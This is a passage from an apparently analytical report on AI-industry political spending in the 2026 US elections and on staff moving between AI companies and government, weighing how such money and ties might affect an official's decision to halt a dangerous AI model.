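Published accounts have nevertheless repeated the announced sums. Koltai and Scripps News both write that Leading the Future's named donors gave it $125 million, but the filings show about $75 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) says that AI companies, executives and investors have given industry-linked groups over $180 million. That figure probably includes promises, because Leading the Future's announced $140 million and Anthropic's $40 million add up to $180 million. Using Leading the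 Future's recorded receipts instead of its announced total brings the sum to about $116 million. The figure of nearly $200 million that circulated in the spring is likewise close to the sum of two announcements, Leading the Future's $125 million and Meta's $65 million.

Promised donations can still add to the political price of a halt order. A senator who reads that an industry has $140 million to spend may grow cautious whether or not the donors have handed over the money, and donors can announce a sum without paying anything.

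### Public First and Anthropic's share

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to counter Leading the Future. It wants states to keep their power to regulate AI, whistleblowers to have legal protection, and companies that build advanced AI to be required to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing. Koltai found that its super PACs, like their rivals, ran ads friendly to Trump for some voters and hostile to him for others, without mentioning AI.

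The nonprofit Public First Action is at the top of this network. On June 30, 2026, it said it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). No federal filing can confirm the total. Anthropic had given $20 million by then, at most a quarter of that total.

In July, Anthropic announced another $20 million for Public First Action, bringing its total to $40 million. Scripps News reports that Anthropic gave half of the nonprofit's $80 million, but this compares Anthropic's new total with an earlier total for the nonprofit. If the July gift came on top of the $80 million, the nonprofit has raised at least $100 million and Anthropic's share is 40 percent or less. Most of the other donors' names are not public.

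*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave money to Public First on the condition that it not be used on elections. The nonprofit could easily have kept to this condition, because it had raised about $60 million from other donors and passed only $24.3 million to its super PACs. But Anthropic's gift may still give Public First more to spend on elections, because it can pay for staff and issue campaigns and so free other donors' money for candidates.

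Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million directly to Public First PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave it more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. But named individuals supplied only about $4 million of the money in Public First's super PACs. More than four-fifths came from the nonprofit, and filings don't show who gave the nonprofit that money.

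By this measure, Leading the Future's super PACs are the more open of the two, since their filings list the people behind nearly every dollar. Anthropic did publish its own gifts, though the law didn't require it to. Critics suspect Anthropic wants rules that would help its business, but the filings can't show whether they are right.

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC that Democratic organizers founded with support from tech workers, also campaigns for strict AI rules. It had nearly $400,000 at the end of June. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that the group spent over $1 million in each of two House races, so it has evidently raised more since June.

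### Meta and the states

Meta has put company money into state elections. It announced $20 million for a committee in California and $45 million for a second committee, the American Technology Excellence Project. A committee it backs spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for the legislature and other state offices. Such committees report to each state separately, so federal records don't show how much of the $65 million Meta has paid. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have traditional corporate PACs that give to federal candidates in both parties, and Nvidia has none.

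*AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a new group linked to the AI industry paid for a burst of advertising in the state's Democratic primary for attorney general. The attorney general could seek an injunction against an AI company.

### Money for the president's causes

The federal agencies that could halt a model answer to the president, so a gift to one of his causes may affect a halt order more than an ad in a House race would. In September 2025, the Brockmans gave $25 million to Leading the Future, and Greg Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., the super PAC that supports Trump. His gift was the largest MAGA Inc. received in the second half of that year and about a quarter of the $102 million it raised in that period, according to Fox News' *Trump-aligned super PAC enters 2026 midterms with nearly $300M war chest*. Brockman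 said that his political giving reflected support for American innovation and "constructive dialogue between government and the technology sector".

OpenAI says that the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future personally, and the filings list them as individuals. Brockman acknowledged that the distinction is hard to maintain, writing in an internal message that The New York Times obtained and Truthout quotes that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company". An official considering an order against OpenAI would surely know that Brockman, its president, is one of Trump's largest donors.

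The watchdog group Public Citizen has counted more than $220 million from AI executives to Trump's super PAC and other projects associated with him. The executives all met him in late September, when he said the industry should police itself. Robert Weissman, the group's co-president, says they "have bought the table" at which the government makes AI policy. The total combines gifts that anyone can look up, such as Brockman's, with money for projects that are much less transparent.

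One of these projects is the $400 million White House ballroom. The White House named 21 corporate donors without saying how much each gave, and Public Citizen's *Ballroom Billions* found that the funding agreement lets donors remain anonymous. Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* counts a total of $48.6 million in gifts from 28 large technology companies to the ballroom and Trump's inauguration.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that critics of the ballroom gifts were "wrongly claiming" conflicts of interest and would also complain if taxpayers paid for the ballroom. Fortune (2026) reports Public Citizen's finding that 14 of the 27 known corporate donors have received new or expanded federal contracts, worth more than $50 billion in total, since work on the ballroom began. But the donors include big defence contractors, which win large contracts under every president. The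 Brennan Center lists people who gave MAGA Inc. millions and later received government posts, including Jared Isaacman, who gave $2 million and now runs NASA. A president risks little by appointing a donor and would risk far more by overlooking a dangerous model, so these appointments don't show that he would overlook one.

Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, has spent more on elections than any other head of a leading firm. His America PAC spent about $200 million to help elect Trump in 2024 (Merica, 2024, *Elon Musk's America PAC spent about $200 million*). Some put his spending on the 2026 elections at more than $445 million, but that figure is hard to confirm. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, which uses federal filings up to November 13, shows America PAC spending $86.7 million in general-election races that had been called by then. That total excludes primaries and any money Musk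 gave to other committees, so the larger figure may be correct.

Even the $86.7 million is more than Leading the Future's whole network has received. Musk also has rocket, satellite and car businesses, and nobody outside his companies can say how much of this money has to do with AI. Whatever the money was for, an official who wanted to halt an xAI model would have to expect Musk's opposition.

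## What did the AI money achieve in the 2026 elections?

Most of the candidates whom the AI industry's super PACs supported in 2026 won, but most of them were likely to win anyway. In the super PACs' most expensive race, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety law lost to a colleague who had co-sponsored it. The money may still have influenced politicians who weren't in those races, whom the donors also hoped to impress.

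### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent about $135 million with its affiliates in the 2024 elections. Someone familiar with Fairshake's approach told The New Yorker that it would help pro-crypto politicians, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart". Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*, which repeats the remark, adds that many of the ads didn't mention crypto. One called a candidate a "liar" and a "bully". Few people vote on crypto, so attacking a candidate's character was likely to do more damage than attacking their position on it.

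Fairshake concentrated its attacks on a few critics. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) lists $40 million spent to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, and $2 million against Representative Jamaal Bowman of New York. All three lost. Crypto groups also favoured candidates of both parties who were nearly certain to win. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards friends cheaply and raises a group's success rate. In 2024, 82 percent of the candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, a related advocacy group, had at least a three-in-four chance of winning.

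The crypto industry then got much of what it wanted from Congress. According to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, two new senators whom crypto money had helped, voted for a landmark cryptocurrency law. They might have voted for it anyway, but the outcome encouraged AI investors to try the same thing. Leading the Future, which Fairshake's strategist Josh Vlasto helps run, announced that it would support candidates who shared "the pro-AI agenda" and oppose those who didn't.

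### The primary in New York's 12th district

Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and former engineer at the software company Palantir, entered the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan in October 2025. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future made him its first target and departed from Fairshake's method by attacking him on AI itself. An early ad claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", as WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) recounts.

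Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is about 30 percent of the $27.38 million it spent on primaries nationwide, a total given in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* (UA.News). Public First spent about $15 million supporting Bores, and the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen added $3.3 million through his own super PAC. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, by 35 percent to 39 with nearly all the votes counted, according to *Micah takes Manhattan* (City & State, 2026). Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, came a distant third.

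Lasher had other advantages. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, had once employed him and chose him as his successor. Governor Kathy Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also endorsed him, and Bloomberg spent $10 million to support him. With Leading the Future's $8 million added, outside groups spent about $18 million to Bores's disadvantage and about the same amount to his advantage. People expected Lasher to win (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

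The attack may have won Bores many of his votes, even if it also lost him the last few points he needed. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety rules, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He argued that the backlash brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Calvin has an interest in that conclusion, and $18 million of advertising in Bores's favour surely helped as well. But the attack did make Bores the best-known AI critic in a crowded field.

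If Leading the Future wanted to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of that seat, it failed. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either.

Leading the Future may have cared less about who won the seat than about warning other politicians. Adam Kovacevich runs Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group whose corporate partners include OpenAI. He told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant to signal to politicians that they will become targets if they lead a push for AI rules without the industry's input. If he is right, it matters that the group attacked the law's sponsor and spared a co-sponsor, because a cautious legislator might conclude that voting for an AI bill is safe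 but writing one is dangerous.

Before the result, White told NPR that one junior member of Congress would have little influence on AI rules, and that the winning side would use its victory to threaten other candidates. After Bores lost, Leading the Future said surprisingly little. When Axios asked about the defeat, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

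### The November results

According to an early Bloomberg count carried by NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future supported won (85 percent), as did 10 of Public First's 17 (59 percent). Two of Leading the Future's races, including the Senate race in Mississippi, were still undecided, so its final total should be between 41 and 43. The maximum falls to 42 if the other undecided race was Aaron Flint's House race in Montana, which was too close to call the morning after the election and which he later lost.

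A group can have a high success rate without influencing anyone if it mostly backs likely winners. Suppose it supports 48 candidates, of whom 40 have a 95 percent chance of winning and eight have a 40 percent chance. It can expect about 41 winners even if its money makes no difference. Leading the Future's choices were also cautious. In September it announced support for four House Democrats and four Senate Republicans, and analysts at the Cook Political Report considered none of the eight races competitive, according to Newmoney, a Greek business site that relays MarketWatch's reporting. Sledge calculated in late October that AI super PACs had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

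Counting races also gives a cheap win the same weight as an expensive loss. White, in *Election results*, found that crypto and AI groups together got the primary result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats, or 91 percent, but that only 72 percent of their primary money was spent on the winning side.

The table lists some of the races that are more informative than the overall rates. The amounts come from White, Stan, UA.News, NDTV Profit, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, a Politico report by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler.

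Selected races with AI-related spending, in millions of dollars

| Race | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network, 4.8 for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Florida, governor | Leading the Future, over 2 for Byron Donalds (R) | Donalds won |
| Montana 1st, House | Leading the Future, 0.59 for Aaron Flint (R); Guardrails Alliance, over 1 against him | Flint lost |
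| North Carolina 1st, House | Leading the Future, 0.51 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, 0.61 against her in November | Buckhout lost in November |
| Florida 25th, House | Leading the Future, over 0.3 for Jared Moskowitz (D) in the primary | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th, House | Public First, 0.6 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost to Manny Rutinel (D) |
| California, House | Public First, 3 to a committee supporting Scott Wiener (D) | Wiener won |
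| Alabama 2nd, House | Public First, 0.96 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| California 34th, House | Guardrails Alliance, over 1 against Jimmy Gomez (D) | Gomez lost |

Most of the losers in the table are Republicans, and a more obvious reason than AI spending is that Democrats did very well across the country. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, puts the result a little more than four points further towards the Democrats than public information had suggested. A swing of that size could defeat a Republican whichever AI group supported her. It also makes Public First's lower success rate look worse than it should, since several of its losing candidates were Republicans. Gomez's defeat is more interesting because he is a Democrat, so the national swing can't explain it. Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 supporting the challenger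 who beat him, in addition to what it spent against him.

Leading the Future's worst loss was Darline Graham's Senate race in South Carolina, a seat that had looked safe. Trump won the state by 18 points in 2024. In September, the group announced support for Republican Senate candidates in four states, including South Carolina. As Graham's position weakened in the final weeks, Building the Future joined the group's Republican arm in supporting her. Together they spent $4.8 million, though Bloomberg and White give about $4.1 million. Graham lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

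Graham's defeat shows that several million dollars couldn't save a friendly Republican in a very Republican state, and other politicians will have noticed. Public First's Brad Carson said it shows that "being pro-data center can't help you", but the evidence is too weak for that conclusion. Groups send emergency money to candidates who are already in trouble, so many of those candidates will lose even if the money helps. Graham might have lost by more without it.

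**Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel**, two of the state legislators best known for AI legislation, will enter the House in January. Wiener wrote California's SB 1047 and a later law, and Rutinel championed Colorado's AI law. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign and unseated a Republican incumbent. He also had $977,000 in support from Larsen's super PAC in the primary, on top of Public First's spending against his opponent. Legislators who write AI laws can evidently still win seats in Congress, at least when they have rich supporters of their own.

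Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and another of the group's main beneficiaries, said he wanted "federal guardrails" and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Representative Jimmy Panetta of California, whom the group helped with nearly $600,000, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". But he may have already believed that, and a group looking for allies would naturally choose candidates who agreed with it.

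Public First, an ally of Anthropic, spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a primary. She has promised to regulate chatbots and demand technical standards for AI, but she already co-chaired the House Democrats' commission on AI, so her promise doesn't show that the money changed her views either.

### The backlash

The campaign against Bores did more visible damage to Leading the Future's fundraising than to support for AI rules. After the primary, OpenAI employees who favoured stricter regulation protested, and the Brockmans decided not to give their second $25 million, which would have increased the group's recorded receipts by a third. Greg Brockman said the super PAC had become a "distraction" at OpenAI, according to Marketplace. Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and the group's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself in mid-October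 and said through a spokesperson that he wouldn't give again. He had given only $500,000, so his departure mainly signalled that Democratic donors found the group embarrassing.

Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The super PAC's donors had spent about $8 million trying to punish one assemblyman for his AI law, and one of those donors now had to justify himself to his own staff. Skilled researchers can be harder for companies such as OpenAI to replace than a friendly congressman, because there are few of them and companies compete to hire them.

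Voters had also become more hostile to the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56 percent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their choice. Local voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by Stan's count.

The 56 percent figure probably overstates how many people voted on AI. Asking people about a subject reminds them to care about it, and AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in research by the polling firm Blue Rose Research that Rogelberg cited in June. But AI had risen faster than any other issue, and it may well have risen further after a summer of AI-enabled hacks. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of electricity bills and water. Someone who votes against a data centre may still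 be angry if the government switches off the model they use at work.

Piper argues that Fairshake's method fails for AI because of this public interest. A politician who defies an industry on a subject most voters ignore gains little and can lose their seat because of the industry's ads. But voters who are worried about AI learn from the industry's attacks which candidate is on their side. The campaigns of Bores and Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, fit her argument well. Fiefia campaigned openly against money from AI super PACs and won a seat in the state Senate.

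But public interest in AI can't explain everything, because Fairshake's method failed for crypto too. When Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again in Ohio in 2026, crypto groups spent more than $64 million to stop him, the industry's largest ever spend on a single race, but he won. Brown did campaign on unease about data centres, according to Miller and colleagues, but the strong Democratic year must have helped. Fairshake's reputation had rested heavily on ending his career, and White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear it.

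Sledge's sources think Leading the Future avoided close races in the autumn because it had realized how unpopular the industry was. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News, the group says money has more effect in primaries, where candidates need to become known and haven't settled their views on AI policy. Both may be true. Public First also retreated from most general elections, which suggests the tactic wasn't purely a response to hostility towards one network. Leading the Future still has just over $20 million and says it will spend in the 2028 elections.

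### Did the money frighten anyone?

Critics of Leading the Future say its whole purpose was to scare lawmakers. Sacha Haworth, who directs the watchdog group Tech Oversight Project, says it tried to "intimidate [lawmakers] into not sticking their necks out on AI safety". Zac Moffatt, who runs Leading the Future with Vlasto, speaks instead of "embracing innovation and advancing responsible policies". Its stated mission, which is a little blunter, is to oppose policies it thinks would stifle innovation or help China, "and those who support that agenda".

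The two accounts differ mainly about motive. Any group that openly spends against politicians who hold a particular view gives other politicians a reason to avoid it, whatever its other aims. Public First's founders evidently thought the threat was real. Carson told NOTUS that his network wanted to reassure candidates that "the Death Star" wouldn't destroy them for engaging with AI policy. But he was raising money against Leading the Future at the time, so he had reason to make that group sound formidable.

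Evidence that the threat worked is much harder to find. No legislator seems to have admitted to softening or dropping an AI bill because of super PAC money. The named cases suggest the opposite. Lasher kept his position after seeing what happened to Bores. Fiefia kept his even though the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill, and he says he will continue the work in the state Senate. Donalds accepted the group's help and still supported state rules. Bores said after his defeat that the donors had wanted to make people afraid and had learned "how ready people are to push back".

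These cases can't rule out deterrence, because a frightened legislator would probably say nothing. The politicians who talk about the money are mostly the ones who defied it and hoped to win votes by doing so. A legislator who decided not to sponsor a bill would leave no record, and might tell himself that the bill wasn't ready. In July, Kovacevich said that Congress was putting "little energy" into writing AI standards before the election. Successful intimidation would have that effect, but WYSU also notes that nearly everything else in Congress had stalled. A better test would be whether, after the attack on Bores, legislators stopped sponsoring AI bills more often than they stopped sponsoring other bills.

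It is plausible but unproven that Leading the Future frightened legislators into changing their positions. The threat was probably strongest in the winter of 2025–26, when the group had announced enormous sums and nobody had yet tested it. It is weaker now. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser who works for the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters". He would welcome that outcome, but the November results support him. Some Democrats already see an opportunity in confronting the industry, and Senator Ed Markey has joked about how many subpoenas technology executives would face.

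The money could still help block legislation. Bloomberg points out that blocking a bill is much easier than passing one, and that access to even a few lawmakers can help. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". An official could use existing export controls to halt a model without those votes, but Congress would need them to create a power designed for the purpose.

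## Who moves between AI companies and government, and does it change decisions?

People ranging from engineers to a former British prime minister have moved between AI companies and government, in both directions. Nobody has shown that an official treated an AI company leniently in the hope of working there. Research on other industries suggests that such leniency is more likely to affect the tests officials use to judge how dangerous a model is than the decision to halt one. In 2026, one American official lost his post because he had worked at an AI company.

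### The testing centre

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in April 2026 and held the job for four days. The center is part of the Commerce Department and tests advanced models, some before release. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realizing he had worked there. Anthropic was by then in an open dispute with the Defense Department. The White House had no general objection to industry backgrounds, since it had put two technology investors in charge of AI policy, so it probably objected to Anthropic in particular.

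Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had worked for the Navy's research office, the Energy Department and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but one of its officials said the appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman took over as acting director. He also heads the centre's parent institute and was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (Financial Express, *Who is Arvind Raman?*). In November he still led both the institute and the centre.

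The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). That would pay for 40 specialists at $250,000 each a year, including overheads. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to suit the industry, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. The White House also left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

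Movement between AI companies and government affects halt orders because an official considering one needs someone to estimate the danger. Most people with first-hand knowledge of how the most capable models behave have worked for one of the few companies that build them. A government that refused to hire any of them would avoid a conflict of interest but would lack most of that knowledge.

### Moves in both directions

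The two investors were David Sacks, of the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, and Sriram Krishnan, previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are the largest donors to Leading the Future. Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 (Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*), and Krishnan left in June (Brady (2026), in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*). The Biden White House had recruited AI advisers from a Georgetown University think tank. Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes the think tank's links to an Anthropic investor. In the latest case, Trump nominated a security chief at Palantir, a data and AI contractor, in November to run the federal cybersecurity agency (MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*). The governments and companies involved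 announced the moves in the rows marked "announcements".

Selected moves between AI-related employers and government

| Person | From | To | When | Bears on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny, Benjamin Buchanan | Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | White House | from 2021 | export controls, AI rules | Washington Examiner |
| Paul Christiano | Alignment Research Center; earlier OpenAI | US AI Safety Institute, head of AI safety | April 2024 | testing | announcements |
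| David Sacks | Craft Ventures (stayed a partner) | White House AI and crypto adviser | appointed December 2024, left March 2026 | AI rules, export controls | Reuters |
| Sriram Krishnan | Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI adviser | appointed December 2024, departure reported June 2026 | AI rules | Brady |
| Michael Kratsios | Scale AI, a supplier of training data | White House science and technology adviser | 2025 | AI rules | announcements |
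| Collin Burns | Anthropic | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, director | April 2026, four days | testing | Straight Arrow News |
| Chris Fall | MITRE, then Commerce Department | same post | April to July 2026 | testing | Bennet |
| Michael LoSapio | Palantir | federal cybersecurity agency, director | nominated November 2026 | cybersecurity | MeriTalk |
| Paul Nakasone | National Security Agency, director | OpenAI, board member | June 2024 | national security, procurement | announcements |
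| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute, director | Anthropic | 2025 | testing | announcements |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council, technology coordinator | Anthropic, head of national security policy | 2025 | export controls | announcements |
| Rishi Sunak | UK prime minister | Anthropic and Microsoft, adviser | October 2025 | testing, AI rules | announcements |
| George Osborne | UK finance minister until 2016 | OpenAI, head of its work with governments | announced December 2025 | procurement | announcements |

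The testing centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Christiano gave up a seat on the trust that elects part of Anthropic's board when he joined the centre. Kratsios had already left Scale AI when Meta agreed in 2025 to buy 49 percent of the company for around $15 billion (Axios, 2025), so he gained a link to a leading firm without changing jobs.

Sunak set up Britain's AI testing institute as prime minister in 2023, and two years later went to work for a company whose models it tests. Britain's committee on former ministers' jobs, which could advise but not enforce, told him not to lobby the government for his new employers for two years after leaving office, a period that ended in July 2026. For Osborne, that period had ended years before OpenAI hired him. Sunak's decision to found a well-funded body to look for faults in AI companies' products makes it less likely that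 he was hoping for a comfortable job in the industry in 2023.

The Georgetown case involves money from people who favour caution. Jason Matheny founded the think tank and held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. He brought in Buchanan under a law that lets the government borrow staff from universities. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it. Almost all the think tank's money, $97 million between 2019 and 2021, came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic's first fundraising round. Buchanan helped design limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them.

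Senator Ted Cruz argued in 2024 that such advisers were shaping policy for their funders' benefit. Buchanan says he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The case against him is weak because it assumes that a funder's stake in one company influenced an adviser whom the funder paid only indirectly, on a policy that the company publicly defended years later. The Examiner notes that donors often choose to support people who already agree with them. Donors still affect policy this way, because the people they support are more likely to be available when a new administration needs advisers. Moskovitz has since moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

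### How the ethics rules worked for David Sacks

The main conflict-of-interest rule is a criminal statute that bars officials from taking part in government matters that would affect their own finances. An official with such an interest can sell it, stay out of the matter, or ask for a waiver. Whoever appointed the official can grant the waiver, but only after finding the interest "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the official's work. According to the White House, Sacks sold most of the holdings that might cause a conflict, received waivers for others, and stayed out of matters affecting an interest until he had sold it or received a waiver.

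Sacks could keep an outside job and its salary because he was a special government employee, a category meant for temporary advisers. These advisers may work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365. A day counts if the adviser is paid for it or does more than trivial work, according to the ethics guidance that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) cites. Sacks had said he would split his time equally between Washington and Silicon Valley. Half of the roughly 260 weekdays in a year is 130, so that plan left him no margin.

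In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and seven other members of Congress began investigating whether Sacks had exceeded his 130-day limit, according to a release from Warren's office. About 173 weekdays had passed since the inauguration, so to exceed the limit he would have had to work for the government on about three out of every four of them, or work weekends too. He left the following March, saying that he had reached the end of his time. Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, notes that his days of service had not been consecutive. He now co-chairs the president's advisory council on science and technology with Kratsios, so he can still make recommendations on AI.

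**The waivers** date from March 2025, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), though the White House put a memo on Sacks's AI holdings online only in June. The cryptocurrency waiver is better documented. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), Warren writes that Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto assets, at least $85 million of it his own, and that the remaining holdings in private crypto companies were less than 3.8 percent of his investments. She also asks for the total value of his investments. The total matters because, for someone with $1 billion invested, 3.8 percent would be $38 million.

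The AI waiver covered far more companies. The Times found that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, directly or through Craft Ventures, and that 449 were in companies with ties to AI. The White House had classed only 11 of these as AI interests and the rest as software or hardware companies, although 41 of the 449 had "AI" in their names. The White House accepted that many of the software companies would probably use AI in future, but said they didn't yet do so in any important way. Sacks had sold or was selling his stakes in Meta, Amazon and xAI, the companies that a halt order or a rule on advanced models would affect most directly.

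Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance" in Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). She says they lack the objective analysis that should justify an exemption from a criminal law. The process may also not have been independent. The White House counsel signed the crypto waiver a month after Trump fired the Senate-confirmed director of the Office of Government Ethics, according to The Lever, a news site. Sacks says the ethics office approved his waivers, but the crypto waiver, as Warren quotes it, records only that the White House consulted the office and made the decision itself.

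The case for the waivers is that a government wanting advice from people who know the technology industry will have to accept some who have invested in it. Sacks says the job was "not benefiting me" because selling promising stakes cost him a great deal. Dozens of technology executives defended him after the Times published its investigation, and Fortune (2025) names OpenAI's Sam Altman among the prominent people who responded. The count of 449 companies can also mislead, because a venture capital firm holds small stakes in many start-ups that fail. The public filings don't give the value of his remaining stakes or when he sold the others, so outsiders can't tell whether he gained or lost.

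The waivers probably wouldn't have let Sacks work on every halt order. The crypto waiver covered only "particular matters of general applicability", which means policies that apply to a whole industry. If the AI waiver had the same limit, he could have helped write rules for all AI developers but would have needed separate permission to work on an order against a company whose shares he still held. An order against that company's main rival could have raised the same problem, since it might have made his shares more valuable.

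It is hard to show that his investments changed what he recommended. The Times reports that he worked to remove limits on foreign sales of American chips and struck a deal to send 500,000 AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, which some colleagues feared would give China access to the technology. More chips and data centres would help the AI industry and so, indirectly, many of his investments. His spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal, and Nvidia said that its main contact on foreign chip sales was Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

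Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who wants a pause in the race to build superintelligent AI, has said that Sacks's judgment is a "bigger problem" than his investments. Ethics rules can make an official sell his investments, but a long career in venture capital could still lead him to favour light regulation, and the rules can't do much about his opinions. Sacks's opinions don't always favour the leading firms, however. He publicly objected to restrictions on models in June 2026, and in July he attacked proposals to limit Chinese AI models as a way for OpenAI and Anthropic, which he called a "duopoly", to get rid of open-source competitors.

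### Leniency or expertise?

The usual worry about the revolving door is that officials go easy on companies they hope to join, or keep seeing the world as their last employer did. A more favourable view is that people from industry bring knowledge the government can't get elsewhere, and that officials who want a good job later have a reason to be strict, because strictness shows competence. Researchers have tested parts of both views in other industries, where there are enough people and decisions to count.

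Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving Door Lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for members of Congress. When a lobbyist's former senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 percent, or about $182,000 a year, and stayed down. The lobbyist's knowledge of tax law or Senate procedure doesn't change when the senator leaves, so the drop is a good measure of what clients had been paying for access. But it doesn't show that the access changed any senator's vote, because clients may pay for meetings that achieve little.

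Anthropic hired Kelly and Chhabra after the Biden administration had ended, when many of their White House colleagues were out of office. The study suggests that such connections would have lost much of their value by then. Anthropic was therefore probably paying mainly for their expertise, though it may also have hoped that their colleagues would return to power. An American AI official's connections may not last long in any case, since the testing centre has had three heads since April.

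*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) provides direct evidence of leniency by comparing decisions by US patent examiners. Examiners have a lot of discretion, and within a technical field the patent office assigns applications to them more or less at random. Those who left for private firms had approved roughly 13 to 18 percent more of the applications from the firms that later hired them. They were also more lenient towards other firms that might have hired them. The extra leniency led to patents of lower quality, which counts against the explanation that these firms simply filed better applications.

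Something similar happens at credit-rating agencies. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) found that analysts who went to work for companies they had rated had inflated those companies' ratings, relative to other agencies' ratings, before they moved.

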